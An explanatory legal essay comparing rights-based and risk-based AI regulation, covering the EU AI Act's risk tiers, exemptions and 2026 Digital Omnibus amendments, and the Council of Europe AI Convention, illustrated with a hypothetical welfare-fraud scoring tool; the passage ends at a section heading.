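# Rights-based and risk-based foundations for binding AI regulation

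## What do "rights-based" and "risk-based" mean in AI law?

Binding rules for artificial intelligence draw on two legal traditions. Human-rights law lets people challenge in court what a public authority does to them. In the regulation of machines, chemicals and food, a public body decides how dangerous an activity is and sets duties to match. Lawyers call an AI law "rights-based" if it follows the first tradition and "risk-based" if it follows the second. The choice affects what a company or city must do before it uses an AI system, and whether people wronged by the system can do anything about it. The two main examples are European. The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The AI Convention is a treaty opened for signature in September 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

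### Rights, treaties and regulations

A legal right is an entitlement that a legal system recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* follows the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a right in the strictest sense is a claim-right, which one person has against another when, and only when, the other owes that person a matching duty. A patient's right to confidentiality, for example, matches her doctor's duty to her to keep her records private. A driver's duty to keep his tyres in good order is owed to the public at large, so no individual pedestrian has a matching claim-right. Much of the difference between rights-based and risk-based AI law is whether the duties are owed to particular people, like the doctor's, or to the public at large, like the driver's.

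A justiciable right is one that a person can ask a court to enforce. Some rights on paper are not justiciable. India's constitution, for instance, directs the state to secure a right to public assistance for the unemployed, but lists this among principles that no court may enforce.

A human-rights treaty is an agreement in which states promise to respect certain rights of the people under their power. The one that matters most for European AI law is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. The ECHR binds states and applies to private companies only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people's rights against others, known as its positive obligation. The EU has its own bill of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court of Justice of the EU applies.

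In ordinary English, "regulation" means any rules by which public authorities control an activity. In EU law, it also means a type of statute that applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement it. The AI Act is a regulation in both senses.

### Two ideal types

The two models below are ideal types, which are deliberately simplified so that messier real cases can be compared with them. No AI law matches either one, but the arguments about real laws are hard to understand without them.

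Under a pure rights-based law, the first question is whether anyone may do a given thing to a person at all. Whoever the right binds, usually the state in the human-rights tradition, must justify any interference with it. A single interference is enough to trigger this duty, however improbable it was. The justification normally has to pass a proportionality test, which weighs the aim of the measure against the burden on the person. The person affected brings the complaint, and a court hears it.

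A pure risk-based law sets duties according to how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The duties fall on whoever creates the risk, typically the company that sells a product or the organisation that runs it. They apply once the risk reaches a given level, even if no one has been harmed. A regulator checks compliance and punishes failures. Someone who is harmed may report it to the regulator, but she has no claim of her own because the duty was not owed to her in particular.

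The AI Act contains a definition of risk in this tradition: the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them,

risk = probability × severity,

so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of a small loss can equal a one-in-a-million chance of a loss ten thousand times larger. But the Act does not specify multiplication. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "probability", "severity" and "combination" all leave room for interpretation, and that neither the lawmakers nor the European Commission has published a method of calculation. They also separate two roles that risk can play. In "risk regulation", danger is the reason for having rules. In a "risk-based approach", the amount of danger sets how heavy the rules are. A speed limit that binds every driver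 alike belongs to risk regulation only, while a food inspector who visits the dirtiest kitchens most often takes a risk-based approach. The AI Act does both.

### One tool under two laws

A hypothetical city pays welfare benefits to 40,000 people. It buys a program from a software company to score each claimant's likelihood of fraud, using records such as changes of address, household size and past debts. Each year the program flags 1,000 people. The city suspends their payments for a few weeks while investigators check their claims. The investigators find nothing wrong in 700 cases.

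Under a pure rights law, one of those 700 goes to court. She argues that the city went through her records and stopped her income without good reason, and perhaps that the program singles out people like her. The city has to show that it had legal authority and that the scoring was justified. It cannot defend itself by pointing out that 39,300 claimants had no such trouble, because her right does not depend on how the others fared. If she wins, the city may have to stop using the program on anyone. But nothing happens until she sues, and she can do that only if she learns that the program exists and can afford a lawyer or find free help. The software company may never appear in the case, because the right binds the city.

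A pure risk law would apply before the program launched. The company and the city would estimate the chance that a claimant wrongly loses her payments, here 700 in 40,000, or 1.75 percent a year, and the harm done by a few weeks without income. If the result crossed the legal threshold, they would have to test the program, keep records, train the staff who read the scores and perhaps get approval. A regulator could inspect all this without waiting for a complaint, which would give some protection to people who would never have sued. If the company then halved the errors, the regulator might well accept the remaining 350 a year as "residual risk", the risk that the law allows. None of the people affected could argue that the law should not have allowed it in her case.

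### Where the two traditions come from

Modern human-rights law took shape after the Second World War. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and European governments signed the ECHR in 1950. They had just watched states persecute their own people, often under properly enacted national laws, and they wanted a standard outside any one state's control. That history explains why the state is the main duty-holder, why a single person can bring a case, and why a violation does not depend on how likely harm is. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), for example, police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The Strasbourg court treated this as an interference with private life in itself, without asking how likely the police were to misuse the samples, and found that the blanket policy violated the Convention.

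Risk regulation developed around physical hazards. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) describes its first premise as the belief that officials who attach probabilities to hazards can compare them and defend their choices with numbers. But for many hazards, nobody knew the probabilities. West Germany's environmental policy responded with *Vorsorge*, or foresight, and Sweden's pollution standards took a similar approach, so that authorities could act before the science was certain. This became the precautionary principle, which governments adopted at the North Sea conferences and then in the 1992 Rio Declaration. In 2000 the European Commission set out conditions for using it. Officials needed a scientific evaluation as complete as the evidence allowed, and their measures had to be proportionate to the level of protection sought and open to revision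 when new data came in.

Environmental law also produced two techniques that reappear in AI law. Some rules fix an outcome, such as the EU's binding limits on nitrogen dioxide in the air. Others fix only a procedure. For example, authorities must consider an environmental impact assessment before approving certain large projects, but the assessment does not dictate their decision. Product-safety law added a third technique, a check before sale. A lift manufacturer, for instance, has to show that its lift meets the safety requirements before putting it on the European market. Gasiola and colleagues note that the AI Act's definition of risk closely resembles the one in the EU's rules on policing product safety.

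Risk regulation is harder to apply to AI than to lifts or air pollution. An engineer can measure how much nitrogen dioxide damages a lung, but nobody has a comparable unit for the loss of privacy or an insult to someone's dignity. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU lawmakers responded by changing what is assessed, so that in digital law the assessor looks for effects on fundamental rights and democracy where an environmental scientist would look for toxic doses. They add that much of the assessing now falls to the same private companies whose power the laws are supposed to check. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) likewise traces the main difficulties of the approach to the kind of risk at stake, since there is no agreed scale for threats to fundamental rights.

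### The GDPR as a mixed law

The EU had already combined the two traditions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before it regulated AI. The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU.

Part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consists of individual rights. People can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds on them, have errors corrected and, in some cases, have the data erased. Article 22, in Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under Chapter VIII, as published by Luxembourg's data-protection authority,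 the CNPD, people can complain to a data-protection authority, take the organisation to court and claim compensation.

The other half of the GDPR imposes duties that increase with risk. Under Article 35, an organisation whose planned use of data is likely to create a "high risk" to people's rights and freedoms must first carry out an impact assessment. Gonçalves (2020), in *The risk-based approach under the new EU data protection regulation*, sees a resemblance to environmental impact assessment. She criticises the approach because organisations assess themselves while, in her view, public authorities lose much of their regulatory role.

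In 2014, while the law was still a draft, Europe's data-protection authorities set out how they thought rights and risk fit together. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, was worried that people in the debate were presenting risk as a substitute for rights. It adopted a statement that its chair, Falque-Pierrotin (2014), sent to the US government the following month. In the Working Party's view, risk should change only how much an organisation does to comply and to prove that it complies. A small club with a mailing list may need little paperwork, while a hospital needs a great deal. The people whose data they hold have the same rights in both cases, "just as strong even if the processing in question is relatively 'low risk'". The basic principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, also apply at every level of risk. The organisation's own interest in using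 the data should not count in the risk assessment, although it may count later in deciding whether the use was lawful.

On this reading, the GDPR puts rights ahead of risk assessment. For the welfare program, the city would have to assess the risks before launch, but a claimant could still demand her data or challenge an automatic suspension even if the assessment had come out well. That priority is under some pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a package separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act in 2026. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, settled its negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the governments back simpler rules on what organisations must tell people in some "low risk" situations. The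 Working Party had counted transparency among the rights that should hold whatever the risk, so this change would depart slightly from its position. The change is not yet law. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

### Arguments over the labels

Campaigners often hold up the GDPR, because of the rights it grants, as the model that the AI Act abandoned. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the move away from a rights-based approach weakened the Act's protection of human rights. In 2021 Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, had objected to the Commission's plans on the grounds that companies would weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights, with every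 incentive to play down the danger, and that human rights cannot be balanced against company interests. The point about incentives is strong, but the one about balancing is overstated, at least as a description of human-rights law. Courts routinely weigh most rights against other interests, and only a few, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exception.

*The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) disputes the contrast between rights-based and risk-based law. It argues that the GDPR and the AI Act both use the language of rights to legitimise managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable. On this view, the GDPR was never the rights-based model that campaigners remember. This may be right about why European governments wanted these laws, but it matters less to someone with a complaint, who can use the GDPR's right of access in court whatever the lawmakers'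 motives were.

Neither label fully describes the AI Act. It sorts AI systems into risk tiers that determine which legal duties apply, but the harms it counts include harms to fundamental rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, considers it essentially product-safety law with limited attention to rights. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, in effect disagrees, treating rights as legal thresholds and triggers for procedures within the Act. Ebers (2024), who favours risk-based regulation, criticises the Act in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* for not weighing benefits against risks, relying little on empirical evidence and fixing its risk categories in advance. The AI Convention also combines the two approaches, as a human-rights treaty that requires governments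 to ensure that risks are assessed and managed.

Most AI instruments combine the two foundations, so knowing that a law mentions both rights and risk is little help in predicting how it will work. It is more useful to ask which foundation takes priority when they conflict. In easy cases they lead to the same conclusion. A welfare program that wrongly stops thousands of payments is dangerous and also violates rights. They can conflict if the company improves the program until it wrongly flags only twenty people a year, but the program still uses each claimant's country of birth to calculate the score. A regulator might leave it alone because it is now much safer. The claimants can still object that the city has no business scoring them by birthplace, however few of them it investigates.

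## How does the EU AI Act turn rights into risk tiers?

The AI Act fits fundamental rights into its risk tiers by treating damage to them as a kind of harm, alongside injury and illness. Its lawmakers then judged in advance how much harm to expect from each use of AI.

The Act starts turning rights into risks in its definitions. Article 3 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not name the kinds of harm that count. Later articles name them in a standard phrase, "health, safety or fundamental rights". Article 3 also lists the events that make up a "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows that the list includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, along with deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.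 A human-rights lawyer would ask whether the city in the welfare example may score its claimants at all, whereas under the Act the software company asks how likely the scoring is to infringe someone's rights, how badly, and what would make that less likely.

The company does not calculate its way into a tier, though. Lawmakers fixed the tiers by listing practices and uses, and a company looks for its system in the lists. Probability and severity return only once a system is in the high-risk tier. Since the Omnibus, the scheme looks like this (general-purpose models have separate rules):

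| Tier | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice listed in Article 5 | Nobody may sell or use the system for it | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for two new bans |
| High-risk: listed uses | A use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, unless Article 6(3) exempts the system | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
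| High-risk: regulated products | A safety role in a product that needs an outside check under EU product law | Similar duties, partly through product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Talking to people, or generating text, images or sound | Telling people, or marking the output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older generative systems |
| Minimal | Anything else | Little beyond supporting staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |

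### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans, among other things, scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, writes in *Prohibited practices* that these practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". The word "inherently" reflects rights-based reasoning, because it makes the probability of harm irrelevant.

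Some of the bans are not absolute. The ban on manipulative systems applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Police may also use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists necessity, proportionality and prior authorisation among the safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no public authority had announced any action under them.

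The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers were reacting to the spread of "nudification" apps.

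Lawmakers also took a risk-based approach to ordinary image generators, which anyone might misuse. A provider breaks the new bans if it built the system to make such material. It also breaks them if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate if they follow the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. A company whose good filters occasionally fail may therefore be within the law, although the woman in the picture has suffered the same violation. She keeps any claim that national law gives her over her image, privacy or dignity. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material. Someone who does this at home for private reasons does not count as a deployer, so his case is left to criminal law.

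The European Parliament and Council justified the new bans with a proportionality test, similar to the one a human-rights court applies when a government interferes with a right. In the recitals, the numbered reasons that open an EU law, they acknowledged that the bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, named the Charter rights that the bans protect, and argued that the restrictions are narrow because they cover only realistic depictions and exclude consensual ones. Lawmakers applied the test once for all future cases, whereas a court would examine the particular person and interference.

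### Getting into the high-risk tier

Article 6, in the version that the European Commission publishes for companies, sets out two ways for an AI system to be classified as high-risk. One is based on product law. It covers AI systems that are safety components of products such as lifts or medical devices, or are themselves such products, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. This route has little to do with rights. The Omnibus narrowed it by excluding AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also largely removed machinery from the Act and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

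The Act brings rights into its risk tiers through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. In most of these areas other than infrastructure, an organisation's decision can deprive someone of income, schooling or liberty. The welfare program is almost certainly covered, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

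Classification depends on the purpose that the provider gives its system, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A company might therefore try to avoid the high-risk tier by selling a hiring tool with a contract clause that forbids its use in hiring. The compliance company Enzai reads the Commission's draft guidance to mean that such a clause fails if the marketing contradicts it (*European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*). The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses within the list's eight areas without a new law (European Commission, 2025). Adding a new area would require new legislation.

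### The way out under Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list still escapes the high-risk tier if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that judgment. It does not have to estimate a probability, because the Act ties the exemption to four kinds of task, and Freshfields, a law firm, reads one of the four as enough:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned claim forms by type;
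- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a decision letter;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, such as checking whether a teacher's marks this year are out of line with her earlier ones;
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's documents before a caseworker reads them.

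The argument for exempting software that has little influence on a decision is that it cannot do much harm to the person the decision concerns. Without some exemption, a court office might need a full safety file for its document sorter. But influence is an imperfect measure of risk. A translation tool that turns "I was dismissed" into "I resigned" could cause a claimant to lose her benefit without deciding anything.

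A system on the list that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates things about them from their personal data, is always high-risk. The welfare program scores individuals, so it cannot use the exemption, however accurate its scores are. This rule resembles a rights rule because it depends on what the system does to a person, not on how often it makes mistakes.

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to national authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty in November 2025. Telecoms companies approved, while the EU's data-protection authorities and the consumer organisation BEUC objected. The final Omnibus kept the duty but shortened the entry,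 removing the provider's summary of its grounds. Journalists and campaigners can still see which of the four conditions a company relies on, but not why the company thinks it qualifies.

The width of the Article 6(3) exemption will depend heavily on guidance. Article 6 required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May. The consultation ran until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft, as Enzai quotes it, reads Article 6(3) narrowly because it is an exception from rules that protect fundamental rights. European courts often read exceptions to rights this way, so rights reasoning here decides which systems count as high-risk.

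### Acceptable risk

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates how serious these risks are, including under foreseeable misuse, and adds whatever it learns after the system is in use. It then takes measures in a fixed order of preference, starting with a design that removes or reduces the risk as far as technically feasible, then controls on what remains, and finally information and training for the deployer. It also tests the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set beforehand.

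The residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who judges this or set a threshold. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes filling the gap with a standard from British workplace safety law, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The standard works tolerably for a guard on a saw, but it is harder to apply to the 700 claimants who wrongly lose their payments each year, because the company pays to improve the program while the claimants suffer from its errors.

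The improved program makes only twenty errors a year but still uses country of birth. Article 9 requires more of it than a pure risk law would, because discrimination is a risk to a fundamental right and removing one input is technically feasible. The company would have a hard time defending its use of birthplace. It could reply that without this input the program wrongly flags sixty people instead of twenty, and Article 9 does require an "appropriate balance" between measures. But the article gives no rule for choosing between more wrongful suspensions and the use of birthplace. A court hearing a discrimination claim would start from the use of birthplace and require the city to give very strong reasons for it.

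Article 9 also covers only the risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If people under suspicion wait three months for a decision because the city has too few investigators, the company's risk management does not cover that harm. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess such effects themselves, but that duty has its own practical problems.

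### Conformity assessment and standards

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Outside testing bodies often take part in this for lifts and medical devices, but not for most Annex III systems. Article 43, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, puts every Annex III area except biometrics under "internal control". Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that the design process matches the documentation. A company whose system scores welfare claimants therefore assesses its own compliance, although a regulator can look at the file afterwards.

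The requirements are broad. Training data, for example, must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and companies need to know what that means for their products. The EU usually answers such questions with a harmonised standard, a detailed technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that do are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. This approach has long worked for pressure vessels and toys, but its use for discrimination is doubtful, because the acceptable difference in error rates between two ethnic groups is a political and legal question as much as an engineering one. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, argues that standards bodies are the wrong institutions to handle fundamental rights. Standards can still help with technical questions, such as how to measure error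 rates.

The standards were also late and many national authorities were not yet in place, so the Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Commission had estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year, Niestadt reports. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

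Some people will wait longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its provider changes the design significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could be sold for years without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the city buys its welfare program before December 2027, the claimants may have to wait until 2030 for the Act's high-risk protections. Their rights under the Charter and the GDPR do not depend on any standard being ready.

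### Is this still a rights-based law?

Leufer and Hidvegi's *UCLA Law Review* article with Zornetta blames the Act's departure from the GDPR's model for weaker protection. Leufer and Hidvegi also worry that other countries will copy the Act, as they often do with EU laws, a tendency known as the Brussels effect. The Act's structure supports their criticism. The GDPR's basic duties apply to almost every organisation that handles personal data, however harmless its plans. The Act imposes almost no duties for AI systems that appear on none of its lists, so protection depends on whether EU officials foresaw the danger.

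Article 2 of the AI Act keeps the GDPR in force, apart from narrow exceptions such as the use of sensitive data to find bias. The welfare claimants therefore keep their GDPR rights, and the Act adds duties for the software company, to which the GDPR may barely apply if only the city handles their data. The GDPR also already included ideas about risk. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, call the risk-based approach a pillar of EU data-protection law, although they see conceptual and practical problems in it.

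This answers the claim that people lost protection, but not the complaint that they could have gained more. For example, a police force might use AI to decide which streets to patrol based on area crime figures. The program need not hold data on any identifiable resident, so the GDPR gives residents little protection, and Annex III does not list systems that score places. A law that started from residents' rights would at least have required the police to justify the program.

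Mantelero explains the AI Act as a political bargain that tolerates some harm to individuals in the hope of investment and later benefits. He compares AI with steam power, whose early accidents injured many people. Strict liability, under which owners pay even if they were not careless, would have protected those people best, but it arrived only after safety measures had become cheap. Lawmakers were later lenient with young internet companies too. He calls the Act a "realpolitik compromise" and regrets that it lacks strong principles specific to AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an Article 4a with general principles for all AI systems, but the final Act left it out. The Article 4a that the Omnibus inserted in 2026 deals with the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

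One objection to Mantelero's argument is that his examples concern liability, which matters after an accident, whereas the AI Act requires testing and documentation before a sale, while the technology is still young. The first steam engines faced no such requirements. This objection was strong in 2024, but the high-risk tier now fits Mantelero's argument better, because lawmakers have postponed its duties before any of them applied, partly to save companies money. The new bans show that lawmakers' tolerance has limits, but they concern sexual abuse, which few companies would ask lawmakers to tolerate.

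Ebers wants the Act to be more risk-based. He argues that it over-regulates some systems and under-regulates others because its categories are fixed, involve no weighing of benefits, and rest on little evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that later backed the postponement, supported his research, though he states that the views are his own. His argument has merit regardless of that support, since the Act puts a tool that ranks applicants for a Saturday job at a bakery in the same tier as one that ranks applicants for the civil service.

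Ebers prefers case-by-case assessment, but the provider would be the first to carry it out. Fixed lists make it harder for a company to reason its way out of its duties, and the fight over registration shows how much this matters. Weighing benefits also creates a problem for rights. The savings from catching fraud are spread over every taxpayer and could easily outweigh the losses of twenty wrongly suspended claimants, but rights exist to prevent that kind of trade-off. Vargas and De Gregorio see the EU's turn from science to constitutional values as the logic of its digital policy, not an oversight. The Act does take account of evidence, since the Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" before it may loosen or tighten the four conditions in Article 6(3). None of this proves that lawmakers put the right uses on the list in 2024, so Ebers's call for better evidence still holds on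 that point.

Mei and Sag see the rights in these laws as tools for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They mainly criticize the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose *Digital Empires* (2023) presents EU technology law as centred on people and their rights. They compare European and American rules in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation, and conclude that other democracies should not copy the EU merely because its laws use the language of rights. They do not claim that the American approach is better. The AI Act partly supports their view. Article 1 lists the functioning of the internal market first among the Act's purposes, the EU adopted the Act mainly under its internal-market powers, and Article 9 allows an acceptable level of risk to fundamental rights.

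Mei and Sag's account has trouble explaining cases in which courts strike down EU laws. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, which made telecoms companies store records of people's calls and messages for the police. The directive served security and uniform rules across the single market, the aims that they say underlie EU law, but the court found that it interfered too much with privacy and data protection. The Charter also ranks above the AI Act. If the city's program met every requirement in Article 9 and still violated a claimant's right to equal treatment, the company's finding of acceptable risk would not bind the court.

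## What does the Council of Europe AI Convention require?

The AI Convention places its duties on governments, which have wide freedom in how they meet them and decide what companies and public bodies must do. The convention has no legal force yet because too few signatories have ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound by it.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. As a "framework convention", it sets out broad commitments and leaves the detail to national law. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to an expert committee's feasibility study, published in December 2020. The committee thought that detailed legal duties for AI might be premature, that governments would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. An ordinary convention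 could have given rights directly to individuals, as the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection treaty does. For example, that treaty gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made purely by software without having their views considered.

### Existing rights and graduated measures

Article 4 requires each party (a state, or the EU, that has ratified) to ensure that AI activities, from a system's design to its retirement, are consistent with the party's existing human-rights obligations under international and national law. The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), which helps readers interpret the text but is not authoritative, states that no provision "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The treaty's other duties are meant to make existing rights effective when AI is involved. Article 5 adds a duty to protect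 democratic institutions and fair access to public debate, where the harm often has no single victim who could sue.

Article 4 alone would barely change the welfare claimants' position, because in any state bound by the ECHR the city already has to respect their private lives and avoid discriminating against them. Stoyanova sees this as a missed opportunity, since the feasibility study had called for lawmakers to spell out what existing rights mean for people subject to AI. She also objects to the drafters' description of Article 4 as "an obligation of result". She points out that human-rights courts do not find a violation merely because harm occurred, but ask what the state knew and what it could reasonably have done. Her objection holds if the "result" is an absence of harm, but the drafters may have meant only that a state's law must conform to its obligations, by whatever route the state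 chooses.

Under Article 1(2), a government's measures must be "graduated and differentiated" as necessary, in view of the severity and probability of adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act also defines risk by severity and probability, but the EU's lawmakers listed which uses of AI belong in which grade, while the AI Convention leaves the grading to each government. A government may also rely on its existing laws if it finds them sufficient, since the treaty's obligations are repeatedly to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters count guidance, circulars and court decisions among the possible measures. One country might pass a statute on welfare algorithms while its neighbour relies on data-protection law and a circular to city councils, and both could comply.

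Graduated measures need not weaken anyone's rights. Article 21 preserves existing rights, and Article 22 lets states give people more protection. This resembles the Article 29 Working Party's position on the GDPR, that risk should change an organisation's duties but not people's rights. The treaty's articles on remedies depart from that position because some remedies depend on how seriously the system affects a person.

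### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The treaty therefore covers the city's welfare program and any contractor that runs it for the city. For all other private activity, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The drafters allow for voluntary measures. They also expect governments that choose the second option to change their approach over time, and Article 3 lets a party amend its declaration at any time.

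The first published draft, the "Zero Draft" of June 2022, went much further. According to Stoyanova, it covered the design, development and use of AI by public and private actors, and used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", which allowed it to regulate companies directly. The negotiators removed all of this in the draft of July 2023.

Outsiders cannot be sure which governments wanted the change, because the Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential, as it does for its other treaties. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, and some critics blame American involvement for the weaker safeguards. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, report accusations that negotiators shut out non-governmental organisations, allegedly because the United States would not share certain information with them. The Council of Europe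 replied that it had followed its normal practice, in which governments discuss a draft privately before observers see it. Observers included 68 representatives of civil society and industry.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported. The usual defence is that human-rights treaties bind states and reach companies through them. Stoyanova reads Article 3 as creating a positive obligation similar to those under the ECHR. She finds the article's two options for private actors hard to tell apart in practice, because both require a government to take real measures. But a company that wants to know its duties, or a person harmed by a private employer's software, still has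 to check what measures each country has taken.

Only three signatories had recorded their choice by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*:

| Signatory | When it made the declaration | What it will do about private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | On signing, September 2024 | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them |
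| Ukraine | On signing, May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |
| EU | On ratifying, May 2026 | Apply the principles and obligations by implementing the AI Act, with help from other EU law |

The EU and Norway chose the same option, but the EU tied its promise to the AI Act's risk tiers. An employer in the EU that ranks job applicants with AI will have to meet the Act's high-risk duties once they apply. For company systems on none of the Act's lists, the EU will have to rely mainly on laws such as the GDPR to keep its promise. The EU can argue that this is allowed because the drafters say parties may limit companies' risk assessments to categories defined in advance. Article 27 also requires EU member states that join the treaty to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as they respect the treaty's purpose. Norway's declaration is not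 tied to risk tiers, but its practical effect will depend on the laws Norway passes. Ukraine could in principle end up with stricter rules than either.

### National security, research and defence

Article 3 excludes three kinds of activity to different degrees. One is the protection of national security. A party need not apply the treaty to AI used for this purpose, but it must still respect international human-rights law and its own democratic institutions. The drafters wanted this exception to be narrow. Ordinary police work stays covered unless national security is at stake, and a system built for both national security and other purposes stays covered in its other uses.

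The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could test the welfare program on invented records without coming under the treaty, but the treaty would cover a trial that suspended real people's payments. Once the system is available, its design and development should in principle also comply. The exemption matters most to laboratories that keep powerful models in-house for months.

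The treaty excludes national defence entirely. The drafters based this exclusion on the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, and they note that other international law still applies to military AI.

Federal states can also make the only reservation that the treaty permits. Article 33 lets a federal government limit its commitments to what its constitutional division of powers allows. If a province ran the welfare program and had no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government would only have to inform the province of the treaty and encourage it to act.

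### The principles

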